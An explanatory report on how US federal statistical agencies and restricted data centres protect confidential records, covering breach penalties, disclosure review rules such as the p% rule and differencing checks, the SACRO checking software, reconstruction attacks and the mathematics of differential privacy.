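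The size of the benefit to science as a whole is less certain. Top journals have limited space, so some of the additional articles probably displaced others. A citation in a policy document does not show that a policy improved. Part of the gain came from economists who never used a centre but cited research from one or had colleagues who worked there. Nagaraj and Tranchero's rough calculation favours building more centres, but they did not attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits, which would have to put a monetary value on the risk to privacy.

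Their results also show how unequal access is. Economists without a local centre could travel to one or work with someone who had access, but few did, and the number of papers using the data remains small. Distance held back researchers at less prestigious universities the most. Researchers whose universities do not belong to the network also face site fees. Remote access only partly helps, because the Census Bureau still requires an arrangement with a partner institution and a first visit in person. Some agencies, including the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Federal Reserve Board, accept only US citizens.

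### Breaches and leaks

The Census Bureau punishes breaches at the centres even when nobody is harmed. If the economist emails a result to a colleague before the bureau has cleared it, she loses access temporarily, even if the bureau later finds that the result would have passed. After a third offence, she is banned for life. If sharing the result broke confidentiality law, the bureau suspends her sworn status immediately and may refer her for prosecution. It may also close a centre that has two breaches within 12 months.

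The handbook gives no count of breaches. Even a low count would be only weak evidence of safety, because the logs would not show a researcher remembering a firm's sales figures and repeating them to someone outside the centre.

Leaks are easier to find where organisations have sent researchers copies of data. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on half a million volunteers, for years let approved scientists download the data to their own institutions. Some accidentally posted volunteers' data on GitHub, a website for sharing code, when they published their analysis programs, and the charity had to ask GitHub to remove the files. In 2018 *New Scientist* reported a similar case involving personality-test results from about three million Facebook users. University of Cambridge researchers had shared the data with other academics through a password-protected website. Students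 of one of these academics put the password on GitHub, where it stayed for about four years.

A closed setting would probably have prevented both leaks. A researcher in a federal centre has no copy of the records to post, and a stolen password is little use without a badge and a way into the room. The handbook also addresses the way the Biobank data escaped by requiring researchers to remove any data values from programs they want to take out, after which the bureau reviews the files. In 2021, UK Biobank opened an online platform where scientists can analyse the data without downloading them. Such a platform prevents these accidents only if it also blocks or checks what users export.

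According to the NSF, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, National Center for Education Statistics and Social Security Administration still let some researchers keep copies of data at their own institutions under agreed security rules. This is cheaper and more convenient, but the agency relies on each institution to follow the rules.

### What training an AI model would require

The federal centres were designed for a researcher who runs regressions and takes out a few tables. Green and Ritchie exclude AI modelling from their account of the Five Safes because, like other operational uses, it raises different challenges. Some of these challenges are practical and arise long before anyone asks to release a model.

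A restricted data centre may lack the computing power to train a large AI model. An ordinary processor can fit an economist's regression in minutes, but training a large model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, so developers use graphics processors, chips that do thousands of them at once. A centre must buy these chips or rent them from a cloud company without giving that company access to the records, as NHS England did for Foresight. Storage can also run short. The Census Bureau sets each project's space according to the size of its approved datasets, but a developer may save dozens of copies of a model during training, and each can be larger than the data.

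Bringing in software is difficult. The Census Bureau provides standard packages such as R, SAS, Stata and a version of Python. AI developers usually add many free packages from the internet, which depend on other packages and are updated often. In a room with no internet, staff have to obtain, check and install every one. The application form allows 200 characters for software that a centre does not already have. Researchers also lose the AI coding assistants that many now rely on, unless the centre runs one on its own servers.

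Developers usually start with a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of text, and continue its training on the new records. A fairly small one, with seven billion weights at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. The handbook has one procedure for importing data and another for importing programs, which must contain no data. A pretrained model does not fit neatly into either, because its weights are numbers learned from other people's data and it needs code to run.

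A pretrained model could also carry risks that a list of highway openings does not. Some model files can run hidden instructions when a user opens them. On an isolated network, these instructions could not send records over the internet, but they could hide records in the results that the researcher asks to take out. A model trained on the web may also have memorised facts about named people. On the application form, researchers describe every outside dataset and say whether they will link it to individual records, so that the agency can judge whether the combination would identify anyone. But a researcher may not know what outside information a pretrained model contains.

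A centre could manage most of this with money and staff. It could keep a small collection of pretrained models that its experts had checked, so that each project would not have to import one. The government is also testing a National Secure Data Service with a secure computing environment, which a later section covers. The approval process would also need to change, because the Census Bureau approves a particular method and allows at most two expansions of a project's scope, while AI developers typically try many designs before they find one that works.

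## Disclosure review: checking results before they leave

Before the economist in the previous section can show anyone her findings on highways and small factories, staff check every number, graph and program she wants to take out of the data centre. In this disclosure review, they ask whether someone could use her results, alone or combined with other information, to learn about a particular firm.

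FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023), a handbook for researchers in the American federal centres, sets out most of the tests. The Census Bureau occasionally revises the numbers used in these tests.

### Counting the people behind a figure

Every published figure describes a group of people, households or firms, which statisticians call a cell. If a cell contains one firm, its total is that firm's figure. If it contains two, as in the county with two breweries, each owner can subtract her own figure from the total to get the other's. With three, no owner can work out another's figure exactly without help, and three is the lowest count the federal centres accept.

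When the data include federal tax information, the minimum number of firms is higher for smaller areas. A national figure needs at least 3 firms, a state figure 10, a county figure 20 and a ZIP code figure 100.

Reviewers count firms, not rows of data. If the economist's file has one row per factory per year, ten years of records for one factory fill ten rows but count as one firm. Two factories with the same owner also count as one firm.

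A cell can pass this test and still reveal private information. Suppose a table shows that, of the 12 teachers in a village, 12 have been treated for depression and 0 have not. Twelve is well above the threshold of three, but anyone who sees the table and knows one of the teachers learns that she has been treated. Statisticians call this class disclosure. The federal handbook treats zeros as harmless because an empty cell describes nobody. In this table, though, the zero reveals that all 12 teachers were treated, and a reviewer would have to notice it because the threshold would not flag it.

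### When one firm dominates a total

Business data need another test, because a few large firms often account for most of an industry. Suppose a county has three metalworking firms with sales of $900,000, $60,000 and $40,000, and the agency publishes the total of $1,000,000. The cell has enough firms, but the second-largest can subtract its own sales from the total and conclude that the largest sells at most $940,000, which is within 5% of the true figure. The smallest firm can do the same, but gets a looser limit of $960,000.

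The p% rule tests how good the second firm's estimate is. The reviewer takes the two largest firms out of the total and checks that the remainder is at least p% of the largest firm's value:

X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p ÷ 100) × x₁

Here X is the total, x₁ the largest value and x₂ the second largest. In the example the remainder is 40, or 4.4% of 900. If p were 5, the agency could not publish the total.

The Census Bureau keeps its value of p secret, and a researcher who reveals it commits a disclosure. Secrecy keeps firms from using p to narrow their estimates of a competitor's sales. Suppose the bureau had announced that p was 10 and then published a total of 1,000 for another industry. The second-largest firm, with sales of 60, would know that the smaller firms together sell at least a tenth as much as the largest, and could work out that the largest sells no more than about 855. Without knowing p,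 it could only put the limit at 940.

For pre-1992 data, the bureau uses the (n,k) rule, which blocks a total if the largest n firms account for more than k% of it. It sets n at 2 and keeps k secret. Some agencies have published their limits. *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), an early edition of the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's working paper, quotes one from the Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. The service required at least three observations and would not publish a total if one respondent supplied 60% or more of it, unless that respondent agreed in writing.

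A rule based on shares can block totals that reveal fairly little. If three firms sell 500, 450 and 50, the top two hold 95% of the market, but each can use the total to estimate the other's sales only to within 10% or 11%. The p% rule is better because it measures how closely a competitor could estimate a firm's sales.

### Subtracting one result from another

Two results can each pass every test and still expose someone when combined. Suppose the economist reports that 50 factories near a new highway have average sales of $4.0 million. She then drops one that opened too late for her study and reports an average of $3.9 million for the other 49. Sales total $200 million for the first group and $191.1 million for the second. Subtracting the second total from the first, which statisticians call differencing, shows that the dropped factory sold $8.9 million.

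Rounding gives only partial protection. The federal centres make researchers round averages to four significant digits, so these two averages would appear as 4.000 and 3.900. A reader who knew the exact number of factories could still work out that the missing factory's sales were between $8.85 million and $8.95 million. Rounding the counts helps more. Researchers must round any count from 15 to 99 to the nearest 10, so both groups would appear as 50 factories. Most readers could not tell that the groups differed by one factory, though a local rival might already know.

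Reviewers therefore look for what the handbook calls an implicit sample, the group left over when a smaller sample is removed from a larger one that contains it. If a researcher runs the same regression on all adults and then on homeowners, the implicit sample is the adults who do not own their homes. The implicit sample has to pass the same tests as the two samples the researcher chose. The economist's implicit sample is a single factory, so the bureau would refuse her second average.

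As a result, a researcher who drops a few odd records between the conference paper and the journal article may be unable to publish the corrected result. The federal centres advise against publishing anything from a sample that may still change.

### Hiding one figure means hiding others

Suppose an agency withholds the metalworking total of 1,000 from this table of sales, in thousands of dollars, because one firm dominates that total.

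| County | Metalworking | Woodworking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | 700 | 1,700 |
| South | 400 | 900 | 1,300 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,600 | 3,000 |

A reader could subtract 700 from 1,700, so the agency needs complementary (also called secondary) suppressions, as in the village table. Here it has to blank the other three county figures.

Because sales cannot be negative, a reader can still work out, despite the blanks, that North's metalworking firms sold between 100 and 1,400. That range is too wide to be of much use to a competitor. In a larger table, the agency can choose which other figures to hide alongside the first, but small ones protect it poorly. If South's metalworkers had sold only 20, the column total would have been 1,020, and a reader would know that the hidden 1,000 was at most 1,020. An agency has to check the range that readers could calculate as well as the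 blanks themselves.

A researcher could undo this work by accident. If the economist published North's metalworking total in a paper, readers could use it to fill in all four blanks. The federal centres refuse to release any table cell that the bureau has already suppressed, and they expect researchers to check for such cells themselves.

### Why a maximum is riskier than a regression

The highest income in a sample is one person's income, so anyone who can guess who the richest person is learns the exact figure, however large the sample is. The federal centres release a maximum or minimum only if at least 11 people or firms share it. A median has the same weakness, since it is usually the value of the person in the middle. Researchers instead report the average of at least 11 values around the middle.

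A regression coefficient blends everyone's values. Suppose the economist fits a line that predicts a factory's sales, y, from its distance to the highway, x. The slope of the line is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and each sum runs over every factory. If there are 5,000 factories, the published slope gives a rival one equation with 5,000 unknown sales figures. Even a rival who knew every factory's distance would need the sales of the other 4,999 to solve it for the last.

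The exception is a coefficient that describes a small group. Suppose a regression predicts factories' sales only from whether each has its own railway siding, and a single factory has one. A reader can add the coefficient to the average for the other factories and get that factory's sales. Reviewers therefore want to see how many firms are in each group for every yes-or-no variable whose coefficient the researcher plans to publish. If the outcome is also yes or no, such as whether the factory survived, they need counts for all four combinations.

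Graphs and programs can also contain confidential values. When researchers draw a smoothed curve of firm sizes, they must usually cut off the top and bottom 5% and keep the width of the smoothing secret. Otherwise a reader could subtract that width from the highest value on the graph and closely estimate the size of the largest firm. In programs, FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) usually accepts a threshold such as "income > 100,000" but not "income > 104,326", because such a precise number probably came from the records.

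### Fixed rules or a reviewer's judgement

A centre can apply these tests strictly or treat them as a guide. Under rules-based review, a result passes if it meets every threshold and fails otherwise. Under principles-based review, a trained reviewer starts from the thresholds but decides whether the result, in its context, could expose someone. The researcher can ask for an exception, and the reviewer can refuse a result that meets every threshold.

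Suppose a centre requires at least 10 people per cell, and a doctor wants to publish the average blood pressure of eight patients with a rare disease. If the patients could live anywhere in the country and the paper gives no other details about them, nobody is likely to recognise them. Fixed rules would still block this result, even though they would allow the table about the 12 teachers.

Fixed rules are easy to apply and predictable. Researchers can test their own results before they submit them, two reviewers will reach the same answer, and a centre can justify a refusal by pointing to a number. But because nobody considers the context, the centre has to set its thresholds for the riskiest cases, which makes them too strict for most others.

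Using judgement avoids some of these errors but introduces others. Reviewers may disagree about the same table, or let a result through because the applicant argued well. It also takes more skilled staff, who need to understand both the statistics and what outsiders might already know about the people in the data. Even so, in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, Smith, Albashir and colleagues describe a general move towards principles-based review in trusted research environments. They say this approach lets researchers publish a wider range of results, including some that are safe but break a restrictive rule.

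Most requests involve ordinary tables and regressions. Fixed rules are quick to apply to these and seldom wrong, so it makes sense to save judgement for unusual requests. The American federal centres divide the work roughly this way.

### The Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board

The Census Bureau set up its Disclosure Review Board in 1995 (McKenna, 2019, *A History of the U.S. Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board*). The Board sets the rules and decides cases the rules do not settle. It also clears the bureau's official products, and its members discuss whether each one carries risks the standard rules would miss. All 12 members come from inside the bureau (Quinterno, 2026, *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*).

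Most research results never reach the Board, because a disclosure avoidance officer at the bureau's headquarters can usually approve them on its behalf. The economist first writes a memo describing each sample, and adds the counts behind her figures, the results of the dominance test and proof that she has rounded correctly. The administrator of her centre then checks the request and sends it to the officer.

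The officer sends a request to the Board if, for example, the results have small cells, cover only part of a state or use an unusual method. The Board meets every Monday and considers requests that officers submit by noon the Wednesday before. The researcher explains in plain language what the result means and why she needs it in that form. The Board may then suggest a safer way to make the same point.

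A request also goes to the Board if it contains more than 5,000 estimates from the same sample, or more than one estimate for every 30 people or firms in the sample, whichever is lower. A sample of 15,000 people, for example, allows 500 estimates without going to the Board. A coefficient and its standard error count as one estimate, and so does each plotted point on a graph. The bureau sets this limit to guard against reconstruction, because each additional figure gives an attacker another equation about the same records. Researchers can't avoid the limit by splitting a large request into several small ones, because the officer adds them together.

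Researchers can stay under the limit by reporting only whether a coefficient is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant. Such results generally do not count towards the total, and FSRDC says they usually clear review in about a week. Full results take much longer. The Census Bureau now tells researchers to allow six weeks, down from eight in 2024. Neither figure includes the extra time the Board may need, and staff do not speed up a review for a conference deadline.

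The Board must also apply the Commerce Department's 2026 ban on noise to official products. Policy document DS025, which the bureau updated on 31 July, explains how. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the ban covers differential privacy. The bureau can still use synthetic data to fill in missing answers or to let researchers test programs, but not as the final protection for a public product.

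The bureau can still use coarsening and suppression, as well as some random methods that don't change the underlying records. For instance, it can publish a random subsample of records or use probabilistic rounding. When it rounds to multiples of five this way, a count of 7 has a 60% chance of becoming 5 and a 40% chance of becoming 10, so the average result is still 7. Hart (2026) writes in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that a senior committee must approve this type of rounding for each product and that the bureau cannot use it for the 2030 census.

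The ban does not cover research from the federal centres if it carries the standard disclaimer that the views are the author's own, although in August the bureau was still reviewing projects that outside researchers run jointly with its staff. The centres often require researchers to add noise to estimates for areas with fewer people than the least populous state. An outside economist may therefore have to add noise to a county estimate, even though the bureau is barred from adding any to the same estimate in an official table.

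### SACRO: software that does the routine checks

Reviewers spend much of their day on checks that a computer could do. Smith and colleagues reported in 2023 that clearing a request could take over ten days at some busy British centres, and usually took longer if the request included a machine-learning model. They built SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) to remove this bottleneck.

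SACRO changes little about how a researcher works. In the statistics package Stata, for example, she types "acro table" instead of "table". The software makes the table, tests it against thresholds the centre has chosen, and immediately shows her which cells fail. She can redesign the table, let the software blank the failing cells, or keep them and explain why she needs an exception. A staff member opens her request in a separate viewer, sees the flagged cells beside her comments, and decides what to release. She can also attach results that SACRO cannot test, which staff check by hand.

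The developers grouped statistics that carry the same risk instead of writing a separate rule for each one. For example, one test covers both frequency tables and pie charts, because both show counts. Writing the rules precisely enough for a computer to apply also exposed places where the existing guidance was wrong or vague.

The main published comparison with human reviewers comes from the Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish centre for health data. Its staff ran SACRO on results from past projects that people had already checked, and concluded that it was as accurate as a human checker. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the centre was a partner in the project and its account leaves out how many results it tested and how often SACRO missed a risk or raised a false alarm. SACRO could also match human reviewers by missing the same risks they did. The staff found the viewer easy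 to use, but they wanted SACRO to cover more types of analysis in the package R, and the centre's restrictions on software made it hard to install.

By October 2023 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had added SACRO to its training courses and planned to use it. DARE UK, which had funded the project, was paying for a user group to support it. Smith and colleagues expected most British centres that hold confidential data to have the software before the end of 2025. The SDC-REBOOT network now coordinates further work on guidance and tools for checking AI models, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a web page for output checkers.

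SACRO does not solve differencing, because it tests only the current table, which may expose someone when combined with a table that left the centre a year earlier. Smith and colleagues call this "a major headache for all TREs [trusted research environments] with no current satisfactory solution". They suggest that a sufficiently detailed register of how researchers have used each dataset might eventually let software search for such combinations.

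### What reviewers cannot add up

Disclosure review relies on a person who can read the result. For a table of 40 figures, an officer can check how many firms are behind each figure and consider who might recognise those firms. A trained model can have seven billion weights, which nobody can read in this way, so it needs different tests.

Even when every result is readable, reviewers have trouble judging what many releases reveal together. The *2020 census disclosure avoidance handbook* cites guidance from the White House budget office that requires US agencies to consider this "mosaic effect" in their reviews. As a first step, the federal centres give each project a tracking sheet, on which researchers keep a running count of the estimates they have released from each sample.

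But the sheet covers only one project. Ten projects could each publish 4,000 estimates from the same survey of 150,000 people, and none would reach the limit that sends a request to the Board. Together they would have published 40,000 estimates, or about one for every four people. Researchers are supposed to consider results from other projects too, but FSRDC concedes that it may be impossible to know everything that has already come out of a dataset. The National Academies consider it unrealistic to expect agencies to analyse every use of their data. They raise the possibility of a joint leadership team for the agencies' review boards, which would help the boards choose compatible methods so that the risk grows predictably as researchers reuse a dataset.

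The count also treats all estimates alike. A national average and the number of people over 90 in a small county each add one to the total, although the second reveals far more about the people it describes. Differential privacy instead measures how much each release could reveal about one person, but the bureau can no longer use it for new official products. In August 2026, Hart listed which method will replace it for assessing risk as a question the bureau had not yet answered.

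## Differential privacy: limiting what all releases together reveal

An agency can check each of its tables carefully and still publish a set of tables that anyone can solve for the records behind them. Dwork and her co-authors demonstrate this by extending the brewery example to a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each town has one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose the four firms employ these numbers of people:

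| Town | Brewery | Bottler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| South Bend | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 25 | 90 |

The agency withholds the four figures for individual firms and publishes only the totals. A reader can use these to narrow the North Bend brewery's workforce to between 25 and 50 people, but no further. The agency then publishes another total, which shows that the two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, together employ 55 people.

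The reader adds the total for breweries (65) to the total for publicly owned firms (55). This sum counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once, so subtracting South Bend's total (40) leaves twice the brewery's workforce:

(65 + 55 − 40) ÷ 2 = 40

The other three figures follow by subtraction. Statisticians call this reconstruction, which means working out individual records from published totals. Here it also identifies the firms, because each town has only one brewery. With records of people, an attacker usually also has to match a nameless record to a name in an outside list, which is called re-identification.

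The federal centres' minimum of three firms would block these totals, which each cover only two, but it would not remove the problem. Suppose the agency published the combined workforce of every possible group of three firms: 80, 75, 65 and 50. Each firm is in three of the four groups, so a reader could add the totals and divide by three to get the four firms' combined workforce, 90. Subtracting 50 would again reveal the 40 workers at the firm left out of the group of 50 workers.

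Adding random noise to the totals would make the reader's answer less accurate. If the agency published 63, 58 and 42 instead of 65, 55 and 40, the reader would get 39.5 and could not tell how far off it was. But with many overlapping totals, a reader can average out much of the noise, so the agency needs to know how much noise is enough.

### When noisy answers still reveal the data

In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim modelled a database as a column of n zeros and ones, which could record whether each of n people receives income support. In their model, an attacker repeatedly picks a subset of the people and asks how many of them have a one, and the agency adds a limited error to each answer. They proved that if the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, an attacker who asks about enough random subsets can work out nearly everyone's value.

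For 10,000 people, the square root is 100. An attacker can test a guess at the whole column by comparing the counts it would produce with the published ones. If the guess is wrong about a large share of the people, its count for a random subset will typically differ from the true count by dozens. Errors of 5 or 10 in the published counts are too small to explain that difference, so the attacker can reject the guess.

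*Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) concludes that an agency must either add more noise as it publishes more figures, or keep the noise fixed and limit the number of figures.

The attack also works in practice. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes such an attack on Diffix, a query system that adds noise to its answers. In simulations with 100 records, the attack recovered more than 95% of the values on average after 1,150 queries, and more than 99% after 2,050.

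People disagree about how much this matters for official tables. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018), by the economists John Abowd and Ian Schmutte, says the theorem "sounded the death knell" for the methods agencies typically use. Abowd was then the Census Bureau's chief scientist and led its move to differential privacy. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that many different databases may fit the same published figures, so the theorem does not mean every database has a unique reconstruction.

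The objection is correct, but it offers an agency limited reassurance. For the North Bend brewery, 26 different workforces fitted the published figures until the ownership total came out, which left only one. Even when many solutions remain, they may all include the same details about a particular person. An agency therefore has to test what someone could work out from its tables, including those it has not yet planned, or use a method that limits the damage whatever it publishes.

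### The definition

In 2006 Dwork, Nissim, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy as such a limit. In the village table from earlier, 12 of the 38 residents aged 18 to 39 receive income support. If a neighbour already knows about 37 of them, of whom 11 receive it, he can infer from the exact count of 12 that the last one does too.

Under differential privacy, the agency makes the published figure partly random, so that a true count of 11 and a true count of 12 could each produce any result. It then limits how much more likely any result can be under one than under the other. Formally, a randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and every set S of possible results,

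Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) is zero or more. The rule applies in both directions because either dataset can be D.

By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, the neighbour's new odds are his old odds multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities. The published figure can therefore multiply or divide his odds by at most e^ε. The table shows the effect on someone who is initially 50% sure that the last resident receives support.

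| ε | Odds can change by a factor of | A 50% belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.69 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The neighbour in this example knows everyone else's data. For an attacker who knows less, the guarantee relies on the earlier comparison between a release that uses a person's record and one that does not. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, the second release uses another record in place of hers. The value of ε limits how much an attacker's conclusions about her can differ between the two releases.

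The differential privacy guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows and however powerful their computer is. It also holds for anything people later calculate from the published figures without going back to the confidential records.

Bailie stresses that differential privacy is a property a procedure can have, not a particular method of protecting data. An agency can satisfy the definition with noisy tables, synthetic data or, as a later section explains, a trained model. Agencies also differ in what they mean by datasets that "differ in one person's data". Some add or remove a person and others replace one person's record, and this choice can change ε by a factor of two for the same procedure.

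### Adding noise to a count

The simplest procedure, the Laplace mechanism, adds a random number to the true answer. The number is most likely to be near zero, and its probability falls off exponentially on both sides. For a count, the probability density of an error x is

(ε ÷ 2) × e^(−ε|x|)

To see why this satisfies the definition, suppose the agency publishes the result s. The ratio between its probability under a true count of 12 and under a true count of 11 is

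e^(ε(|s − 11| − |s − 12|))

The distances from s to 11 and from s to 12 can differ by at most 1, so the ratio never exceeds e^ε.

At ε = 1, the published figure is within about 3 of the true count in 95% of cases, so a count of 12 will usually appear as a number between 9 and 15. At ε = 0.1, the error is within about 30, and readers learn almost nothing from the figure about the 12 people. The same noise would hardly affect a count of 100,000. Differential privacy therefore reduces relative accuracy much more for small populations than for large ones.

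Noise can also produce impossible figures. At ε = 0.1, the agency would publish a negative number of recipients about 15% of the time. It can change negative figures to zero without weakening the guarantee, but small counts will then be too high on average.

Some statistics need more noise than counts because one person can change them more. Statisticians call the largest possible change the sensitivity, and the noise grows in proportion to it. One person can change a count by 1 but a total of incomes by her whole income, so the agency has to cap incomes first, for example by treating anything above $200,000 as $200,000. At ε = 1, the published total would then be within about $600,000 of the capped total in 95% of cases. An error of that size is negligible in a country's total but could make a village's total useless.

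### Adding up the releases

If an agency draws fresh noise for each release, the probabilities multiply, and so do the factors by which the odds can change. A hundred factors of e^0.1 multiply to e^10, so a hundred releases at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10. Statisticians call this composition. They call the total ε that an agency allows itself the privacy-loss budget, because each release uses up part of it.

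The addition reflects a real danger that someone could average out the noise. If the agency published the village's count of 12 a hundred times, with fresh noise at ε = 0.1 each time, any one figure could easily be off by 20, but the average of all hundred would be within about 3 of the true count in 95% of cases.

This total reflects how much each figure could reveal, unlike the federal centres' count of estimates. A figure that depends heavily on one person needs more noise or uses more of the budget. A table in which each person appears in only one cell uses no more of the budget than a single count, however many cells it has, because adding or removing someone changes only one cell.

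Bailie calls this feature a "double-edged sword". An agency has to consider all its outputs together, and a large publication can have billions of cells. It gets the best accuracy if it knows every table in advance and designs the noise for all of them at once. But the Australian Bureau of Statistics, for example, lets users build their own tables online, and researchers ask for new ones years after a survey. Once the agency has used up its privacy budget, it must either refuse these requests or accept a larger total privacy loss.

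### Why the census used a different measure

Adding up the ε values can overstate the privacy loss. A hundred releases of the village count at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10, yet their average is only about as accurate as one release at ε = 1. Some of the noisy figures are evidence for the true count and others are evidence against it, so they partly cancel. Simple addition assumes that every random draw is as revealing as possible, and an agency that publishes millions of figures would waste much of its privacy budget by relying on it.

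For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau therefore used a version called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which works well with Gaussian noise, whose errors follow a bell curve. If the agency adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the count of 12, nearly all results change the neighbour's odds by less than a quarter. A result above 111 would change them by a factor of more than e, and still more extreme results would change them further. Such results almost never occur, but because they are possible, no finite ε covers every case.

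The newer version measures the loss with a number called ρ (rho), which accounts for how likely each size of loss is. For a count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, ρ equals 1 ÷ (2σ²), so a standard deviation of 10 gives 0.005. The ρ values of different releases add up, as ε values do, so a hundred such releases have a total ρ of 0.5.

Because few people can interpret ρ, agencies usually convert it to ε, and for this they need a second number, δ (delta). A procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

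Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The added δ allows for rare results that break the limit set by ε. Bailie calls this definition "nonsensical", because an agency could satisfy it by publishing its entire dataset with probability δ and protecting it properly the rest of the time. Agencies reduce this danger by choosing a tiny δ, such as the one in ten billion used by the Census Bureau. Zero-concentrated differential privacy rules out that kind of failure, so the census needed δ only to report the resulting privacy limit.

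The choice of δ affects how strong the protection looks. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Near and Darais (2023) convert a guarantee with a ρ of 0.1 to ε using two values of δ. ε is 1.45 when δ is one in a hundred and 4.39 when δ is 10⁻²⁰. They advise agencies to publish the original ρ as well, so that others can convert it themselves.

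### People, households and firms

The guarantee protects whatever the agency treats as one unit. Near and Darais give the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single sale, the noise can hide whether this customer bought 610 or 611, but it may not hide whether they bought more than 200 or fewer than 30. Similarly, a guarantee for single taxi trips can leave a passenger's home address easy to find, because the passenger goes there every night.

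In a census each person usually has one record, but members of a household share an address and often an ethnicity, a language or an immigration history. If ε is 0.5 for one person, the limit for five people together is 2.5, and an attacker's odds about something all five share can change by a factor of up to about 12. An agency could apply the 0.5 limit to whole households instead, but to protect households of up to five people it would need about five times as much noise in its counts of people, and larger households would require more.

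Businesses are even harder to protect. If the agency in the brewery county treats one worker as the unit of protection and adds Laplace noise at ε = 1 to each total, a reader who repeats the calculation will usually get within 2 or 3 of the North Bend brewery's actual number of workers. The noise hides whether a particular person works there, but the law also protects the brewery. If the agency instead makes the firm the unit and allows for firms of up to 100 workers, the error can easily reach 300, which makes a total of 50 worthless.

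Dwork and her co-authors are right that noise prevents an exact solution, but differential privacy cannot make this table both safe for the firms and useful to someone planning a new brewery. Because the county has only four firms, the agency would do better to publish figures for a larger area.

### Records that give away other records

An attacker who knows how a contagious disease spreads can assume that either all five members of a family living together had it or none did. The published count of cases is five higher if they had it, although each person has only one record. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised this problem in 2011. As Bailie explains their result, differential privacy assumes that people's records are independent of one another.

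Both men later helped write *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, which interprets the guarantee without that assumption. Under this interpretation, ε limits only what an attacker learns because the agency used a particular person's record. If the mother's illness is obvious from the records of her husband and children, removing her own record would not prevent the disclosure.

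This makes the guarantee consistent, but the mother may reasonably care more about her neighbours finding out than about whose record revealed it. To protect families from this kind of inference, an agency has to choose a larger unit or a smaller ε.

### Facts about a group that harm its members

Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups, even very small ones. In the earlier example of a village where all 12 teachers have been treated for depression, an agency using ε = 1 for each figure might publish 11 treated and 1 untreated. A reader would still conclude that any one teacher had probably been treated. If the agency had replaced her record with an untreated person's, the reader would have reached almost the same conclusion about her. Using ε = 0.1 would add enough noise to hide the pattern, but it would also hide nearly everything else about the 12 teachers.

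Larger groups get less protection from noise. Noisy counts at ε = 1 would not have hidden Japanese American neighbourhoods from the army in 1942, because a block with 200 such residents would still have shown about 200. An agency that wants to prevent this harm has to withhold the table.

### What a large ε means

Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most situations. They add that many organisations have used values up to 20, and that experiments at the higher end have not always found meaningful protection. An ε of 20 is useless as a limit on odds because it allows them to change by a factor of about 485 million, enough to turn a wild guess into near certainty.

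However, the reported ε can make a guarantee look weaker than it is. The Census Bureau announced an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) used the original ρ of about 2.63 to assess how well an attacker could tell which of two possible records a person had supplied.

If the attacker accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, the guarantee caps the rate of correct detections at about 70%. The reported ε and δ would allow a rate of almost 100%. An ordinary guarantee with an ε of about 4.25 would give the same 70% cap. For false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, Terada and colleagues found matching ε values of 2.94 and 3.18.

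These figures show that critics should not judge the census by 19.61 alone, but not that its protection was strong. An attacker who can detect the truth 70% of the time with few false alarms has learned a lot, although only someone who knew almost everything else in the data could come close to that limit. Terada and colleagues also estimated that, against the noise the bureau actually used, such an attacker could detect the truth about 49% of the time instead of 70%.

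### Older kinds of noise

Agencies added noise long before they used differential privacy. The Census Bureau began swapping records in its census tables in 1990, and since 2002 it has added noise to employers' data before producing its Quarterly Workforce Indicators. Neither method came with a stated limit on how much all the published figures could reveal together.

The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. Suppose an agency adds a whole number between −10 and 10 to the count of 12, with each number equally likely. The typical error is larger than with Laplace noise at ε = 1, but one time in 21 the agency will publish 22, which is impossible if the true count is 11. The neighbour who knew about everyone else would then be certain that the last resident receives support. Laplace noise never gives that certainty, because either count could produce any result.

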